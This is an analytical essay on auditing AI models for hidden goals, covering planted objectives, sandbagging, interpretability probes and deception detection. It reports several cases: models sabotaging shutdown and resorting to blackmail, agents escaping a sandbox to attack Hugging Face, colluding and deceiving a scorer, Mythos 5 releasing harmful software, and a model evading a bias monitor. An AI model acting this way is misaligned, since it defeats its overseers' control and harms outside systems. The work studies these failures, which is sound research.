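Researchers can test whether auditors are able to discover an unknown goal by planting one in a model without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of doing whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, which are programs that score a language model's outputs during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four auditing teams identified the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

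*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar game with models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the auditors couldn't identify these models from their outputs alone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also cautions that a method that works once the auditors know the answer might not have worked before they knew it. The game had only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate.

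Asking the model directly about its goals is not a reliable alternative. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama model answered 22 yes-or-no questions from an audit and confessed falsely on four of them, including to having a hidden objective. An auditor would need to compare a suspect model's confessions with those of a model that has nothing to confess.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an automated investigator so they could repeat the audit many times. They gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some learned the behavior from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess, which produced 56 models. The investigator, which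 ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and submitted ten guesses at its hidden behavior, succeeding if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
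| Summaries from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tools worked only through text. For example, when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated such users and discovered the favoritism. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. These tools made the investigator slightly worse on the models with stronger training against confession.

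Internal evidence often failed to suggest the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. Sparse autoencoders picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The attempt to make models more honest led them to claim misalignment they didn't have, so the investigator pursued false leads.

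The success rates are generous because an auditor who submits ten guesses and gets one right still has to eliminate nine wrong ones, using tests for which the guesses predict different results. All 56 models also had a planted behavior, so the rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report a planted behavior in a model that had none. The researchers found that every model showed its behavior more often than ordinary Llama did, but a later paper applied a stricter check to 13 AuditBench models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) required a model to show its stated behavior in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. The paper's detection method worked on all seven, but auditors can't expect to find a planted behavior that hardly appears.

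### Whether access to the inside reveals goals

Finding a planted behavior doesn't show that anyone can read a goal from a model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that how much internal evidence matters depends on what a goal is. For interpretationists, among whom they count Dennett and Davidson, a system's internal states are not directly relevant. For representationalists such as Fodor, a system must have internal states that represent the right things and play the right role in producing its behavior in order to have a goal.

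Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier for representationalists because we have "perfect internal access" to language models, even though we have much less behavioral evidence about them than about people. They argue that language models represent the world, citing a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. A probe could read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. They leave open whether language models also have desires, because they count a representation as a desire only if it guides action in a stable way. They suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, could explain how a model's behavior varies with its prompt.

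Researchers can read every number in a model without knowing what the numbers represent. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they need to know more than which concepts a model is using. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to know whether the model believes something or wants it, because believing that banks often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from having this as a goal.

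Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would record a system's important beliefs and goals as they occur. For the refund agent, an entry might read "Goal: the conversation ends soon. Judgment: paying will end it. Action: pay." If accurate, such a log would be strong evidence against fair settlement as the agent's goal. Chalmers points out that a model's written reasoning often misstates why the model acted and leaves out important steps, so it can't be relied on as a thought log.

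He also explains why probes work better for beliefs than for goals. Researchers need labeled examples to train a probe. They can check which pieces are on an Othello board, but to label examples by goal, they would already need to know which systems have which goals. Planted objectives provide some labels, although a probe that works on them may fail on goals that arise in other ways.

Friedman and Duede argue that probes have trouble identifying even beliefs. For the purposes of a trial, a defense lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Similarly, a probe that detects which sentences a model treats as true could succeed whether the model believes them or only accepts them. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman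 and Duede conclude that current probes are too coarse to make this distinction and that researchers need to observe behavior across many contexts.

The refund agent poses the same problem. The fair decision is nearly always the one that follows the shop's rules and the one a reviewer would approve. A probe for fairness might therefore be detecting fairness, rule-following or likely approval. The investigator can find out which only by constructing cases where these differ, not by examining more activations from the same kinds of case.

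Friedman and Duede use an example from neuroscience to show why researchers should study behavior first. Researchers studying weakly electric fish initially used electrical signals that covered the fish's whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realized that prey produce much narrower signals. When they tried narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

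The criticism is convincing against probes that only find correlations, but experiments that alter activations partly address it. In the Othello model, researchers changed the activations representing a black piece on one square to represent a white one. The model then made moves that suited the altered board, which is better evidence than a correlation that it was using the representation. Friedman and Duede direct their criticism at current techniques and accept that internal methods can be valuable. Behavioral tests are weakest when a model recognizes that it is being tested, and this is when reading its activations is most useful.

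### When an internal finding decides between rivals

Internal evidence can show how a system would behave in situations nobody has tried, and so whether two attributions of goals really predict equally well. This makes it relevant to goals even if Dennett is right that nothing deeper decides between Brown's and Jones's interpretations of Ella.

Suppose researchers find activations that represent how long the refund agent expects a conversation to last, and increase this estimate without changing the request. If the agent starts paying forbidden refunds, and stops when they reduce the estimate again, then "fair settlement with random errors" is wrong, because under that explanation the change would make no difference. The researchers can confirm the result with customers who actually threaten long arguments. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* similarly proposes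 using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store them. If changing the estimate had no effect, the result would be less decisive, because the agent might not care about speed, or another part of the model might be doing the same job.

Suppose instead that some activation is high before most of the forbidden refunds, but changing it doesn't affect the agent's behavior. The shop could still use the activation to stop those refunds, and it would allow a shorter description of the agent's record. But it would not show which goal the agent has, because it might reflect either an unusually confusing request or an expected delay. Earlier work on backdoored models found the same difference between features that detect a trigger and features that control the response.

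Finding a cause doesn't always identify a goal either. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with planted objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert. When the researchers suppressed certain internal features, the planted behavior disappeared completely, and it still didn't appear in the models' ordinary answers. This shows that the features help produce the promotion, but not whether the model has the goal of selling the dessert or a habit of mentioning it. A model with that goal might look for other ways to increase sales, so a test that offered some would help distinguish the two.

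Other findings fit both rival goals. For example, the agent may estimate the length of the conversation before every decision. An interpreter who attributes the goal of quick endings can say that the agent wants to finish soon, and one who attributes fairness can say that a fair clerk needs to know whether there is time to ask for a receipt. A theory of what the activations represent may not help either. Chalmers divides the main theories into those based on what a state carries information about and those based on how the system uses it. If every decision in training was both fair and quick, an internal state that tracked one also tracked the other. Chalmers notes that theories based on use often leave the content of a state indeterminate.

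The two interpreters could still disagree about what the agent would do if someone altered the estimate or removed its effect on the decision. Dennett's claim that no deeper fact decides between their interpretations would be right only if they also agreed about that and every other possible alteration. A handful of experiments can't establish that they agree on all of these.

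## Cases where observers disagreed about an AI system's goal

When a real AI system does something surprising, people propose several explanations, and investigators have to work out where those explanations predict different behavior. They seldom start with two clearly stated goals to compare.

### Models that resisted being shut down

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, gave models a series of simple math problems. Partway through, the model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and continued with the problems. Palisade's paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models and reports sabotage by models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

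The sabotage could come from a desire to survive, a desire to finish the problems, or an attempt to follow conflicting instructions. Observers who attribute a desire to survive have to treat the trials in which models let themselves be shut down as noise. Sabotage that continues after a clear instruction to allow the shutdown would likewise have to be noise if the models were only trying to follow instructions.

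In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built a similar environment at Google DeepMind, varied what they told Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran 1,000 episodes under each condition.

| Condition | Complied with the shutdown |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with a statement that this instruction comes first | 100% |
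| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% in the first row is the share of episodes in which Gemini asked for the next problem immediately, the only behavior Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted as complying. In the other 93%, it often tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the shutdown script instead of sabotaging the shutdown. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two teams' rates aren't comparable.

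The last two rows best test for a desire to survive. A model with that desire would have more reason to resist if it expected to be wiped, and would still have a reason after finishing its work. Gemini complied in both conditions, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 samples each. By the rule of three, 1,000 episodes without resistance imply a resistance rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, and 500 imply a rate below 0.6%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models may have a mild preference for self-preservation that clear instructions outweigh.

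The change from 84% to 100% is harder to interpret because the new instructions both stated which request took priority and told the model to keep asking for the next problem. Gemini had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the clearer procedure rather than the clearer priority.

Gemini's written reasoning suggested another motive. When it failed to comply without having been warned, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of episodes. With a warning, the share rose to 89%, though there were far fewer failures. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, and the player assumes that this is another puzzle. A commenter preferred to compare it to a math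 quiz in which someone has told you to let go of your pen if anyone tries to take it, a situation where few people would hide the pen.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions. The last of the four prompts in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* told models that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than their own. They took this as further evidence that the behavior depends on wording. But Palisade also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt rather than the user's message, which confusion about priorities doesn't obviously predict.

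The two teams disagreed less about survival than it first seemed. A Palisade researcher has since said that both attribute the resistance to shutdown largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade never claimed a general survival motive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that most of Palisade's results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

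In the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, a critic and one of the researchers still disagreed about what the result means for more capable systems. The critic argued that a model which avoids shutdown to finish its task is already following the reasoning people fear. Almost any task is easier to finish if nobody switches the model off, so the same reasoning could recur whatever goal a user supplies. The researcher replied that a goal a model takes from its prompt differs importantly from one it carries between contexts. If goals come from prompts, developers can add an instruction that takes priority over them.

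Another commenter proposed giving a model a goal through further training instead of instructions. The model might then resist shutdown even if nothing in its prompt conflicted with the shutdown order. One of the researchers expected stronger resistance in that case, but the post includes no such experiment.

The math problems also can't rule out a desire to survive in other situations. A commenter cited an Anthropic experiment in which a fictional company was about to replace the model with a newer one. Most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the company had stated that the replacement shared their goals. Some reasoned that self-preservation was critical, while others distrusted the statement about the replacement. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes, including faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup. Removing the conflict between goals stopped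 the resistance in the math problems but not in the blackmail experiment.

All these experiments show that a behavior can occur, but not why or how often it does. The number of scenarios the researchers tried also matters. If a behavior appears in one scenario out of 100, a team that tries 200 has an 87% chance of finding it at least once. The Palisade researcher acknowledged this problem and said the team had found the shutdown result in about the second scenario it tried.

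### Whether a model thought it was in a simulation

In 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether some of its models had pursued a bad goal or had acted on a false belief. *Deviant Machines* (2026), an analysis of publicly documented incidents, describes four cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that reached real machines. Its written reasoning repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation.

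Mythos 5's actions are compatible with an aligned goal if it believed the company was simulated, since the attack would then harm nobody, but not if it was willing to do harm and found the belief convenient. In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the test setup and how it was run, and less on misaligned models, partly because the models had described their situation as a simulation. It revised this explanation in September, after finding that the models' reasoning was biased toward concluding that they were in a simulation.

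Follow-up experiments supported the revision. When told that no outside observer would see its answers, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have done harm. A sincere belief about the past shouldn't depend on who will see the answer. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognized that a company was real but reasoned that it was allowed to attack any system it could reach. When the researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often, so a false belief about permission seems to explain part of its behavior.

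Anthropic also reran the scenarios with newer models, which acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The misleading setup therefore can't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. But the comparison alone doesn't show whether the newer models cared more about avoiding harm or were just better at noticing that the systems were real.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a better opportunity to test whether poor instructions were to blame. It ran 122 security evaluations with internet access deliberately enabled and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. Errors in some prompts left the models with no permitted way to solve the task, but some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the institute concluded that the errors did not fully explain the behavior. It still described the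 agent in the most serious case as trying to complete its assigned task, so an agent can use means its developers would never accept to pursue the goal they assigned.

*Deviant Machines* treats a model's written reasoning as an account, the sort of explanation a person gives to justify an action, rather than as a report of the motive. It expresses high confidence about which models carried out Anthropic's four incidents, but only moderate confidence about why. Anthropic changed its mind only about the explanation, and nobody disputed what the models had done.

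### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The largest dispute concerns an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks. In each task, the agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of text as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

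The obvious explanation was that OpenAI's models wanted to steal the answers. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, OpenAI first reported that the models had inferred that Hugging Face would hold solutions and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion from its own forensic analysis.

Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had already worked out a method that gave the right answer to any task. Anyone who attributes the attack mainly to a desire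 for answers must therefore treat days of further work as noise.

The agents kept going because they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. They launched several joint projects to deceive this scorer, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how it worked. In fact, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read their records, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that she too had expected to find agents stealing answers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that she compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to replace it.

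The order of events is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about their motives. The evidence about individual motives is weaker. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour and label every apparent reason for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
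| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have received both of the first two labels, so the labels barely distinguish the rival explanations. When the AI analyst had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues caution that these motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn how the scorer had graded them. They didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

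The finding also corrects the account of the agents' means more than the account of their final goal. Both explanations are compatible with wanting a passing score, since an agent with that goal would steal answers if it lacked them, and would study the scorer if it had answers but expected the scorer to reject them. *Deviant Machines* quotes OpenAI's later description of the episode as "a failed metagame", which fits this reading. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

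Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs but would give the others useful information. This doesn't fit a desire to pass their own tasks. A desire to help the group would explain it, but many of these agents thought the scorer would fail them anyway, because they had already seen an answer obtained in an unintended way. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Because these agents thought they had little to lose, their volunteering is weak evidence of how much they valued the others. Better evidence would come from agents that volunteered while still expecting to pass.

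Training might also explain the cooperation. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in certain cases. The investigators had no mandate to examine that training. A separate study, described by Fortune (2026), found that models sometimes act to preserve other models. The researchers in that study suggested that the models may be imitating human loyalty or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. These explanations predict similar behavior in the situations the article describes.

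*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduced the first stage of the incident with a different model. In each run, 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents worked in separate containers on an offline network, and half of them had tasks they couldn't finish. A single configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating. This suggests that agents can begin to cooperate without an unusual desire to collude. The result is weaker evidence about the attack, since the researchers could not rebuild the vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems that had made it possible.

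### Why the records could not settle the question

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also altered the record of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice.

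Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected to the investigation's narrow scope. It focused on one week, although agents had misused OpenAI's systems before and after it. The investigators also had no access to the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't run it under changed conditions.

Other readers blamed the test. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and an agent that can't succeed honestly has a strong incentive to cheat. One reader called the agents' false belief in a strict scorer an invention, then withdrew the word after another pointed out that the published ExploitGym code does include such a check, which made the belief a reasonable inference.

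Simple experiments could test the main explanations. Researchers could tell new agents, truthfully and convincingly, that the scorer checks only the final answer. Agents whose only goal is to pass should then submit their answers and stop, so agents that kept gathering credentials and access would have some other goal. A second experiment could give agents solvable tasks and ask them to risk failure for the benefit of others.

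The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behavior in similar situations and, ideally, remove parts of the training data to see what changes. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model and closed it to its own researchers. The goal therefore remains underdetermined, because nobody outside the company can run an experiment that might settle it, and at present nobody inside can either.

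### Why deception is hard to label

Mythos 5's statements about a simulation could be sincere mistakes or excuses. The difference matters for building a deception detector, which would warn developers when a model is trying to mislead them. To test such a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need.

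Labeling a model's behavior as strategic deception requires claims about both what the model believes and what it wants. A model that makes a false statement may know the truth and want to mislead, or it may believe what it says and want to inform. We could infer its beliefs from its statements if we knew it was honest, but to check its honesty we would need to know its beliefs. Smith and colleagues found that prompts can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts something it said in another conversation may be honest both times. They conclude that labeling strategic deception is difficult at best, and that for current models the right label may be underdetermined.

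A behavior can reliably mislead people without any plan to mislead them. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden, because it has learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player's bluff does involve a plan, since it depends on what she thinks her opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly skeptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it has probably learned a habit.

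The same distinction applies to a model that summarized loan applications. Researchers rewarded it for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing disfavored applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people. Telling the model that no monitor would read the summary could help separate the two, because a model that planned would have less reason to disguise the bias, while a reflex would produce the same summary as before. Role-play adds another ambiguity, because many test scenarios come close to asking the model to play a deceiver.

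Researchers have responded to this problem by trying to make the label easier to assign. Some look only for lies, meaning statements that a model believes to be false. They then don't have to determine the model's goals, but they still have to determine its beliefs. Others take labels from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but doubt that it will always work, and Anthropic's revised view of Mythos 5 is a reason for caution even now. A third group trains models to deceive, as with the sleeper agents, but such a model may also be carrying out a reflex. Smith and colleagues think all these methods are worth pursuing but expect them to run into much the same problems.

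They recommend changing a model's circumstances and checking whether its behavior follows its beliefs, and they cite the Google DeepMind study of shutdown resistance as an example to follow. Nanda worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent endorsement, but the study does show that a few well-chosen changes can reveal a lot.

### What each side counted as noise

The shutdown experiments made the most progress because researchers could remove the unfinished task and run the same models again. Models with a strong desire to survive would have kept resisting, but none did. The remaining disagreement is about which trials reveal the model's goal. Rajamanoharan and Nanda attribute resistance under unclear instructions to confusion and consider obedience under clear ones a better guide. Their critic thinks the resistance shows how the model reasons by default, and that obedience to an instruction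 that mentions shutdown by name shows only that developers can patch one behavior at a time.

The critic predicted that a general statement, such as that the model's real goal is to obey the user's intent, would not stop the model from resisting shutdown. The researcher who replied expected the same result, but on the grounds that the model doesn't know what the user intends in such a strange situation. That experiment therefore would not decide between them. A more informative test would make the user's intent obvious without mentioning shutdown. If the resistance then disappeared, confusion would be the better explanation.

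In the Hugging Face case, what looks like an exception depends on which records are used. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers made up only 3.5%, and someone could describe the attack as a rare departure from ordinary behavior. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined the attack, so in that group the exceptions were the few that held back. Both figures can be true because most agents never used the board. Finding the board worked much like a trigger, so the higher figure is the better guide to what the other agents might have done if they had found it.
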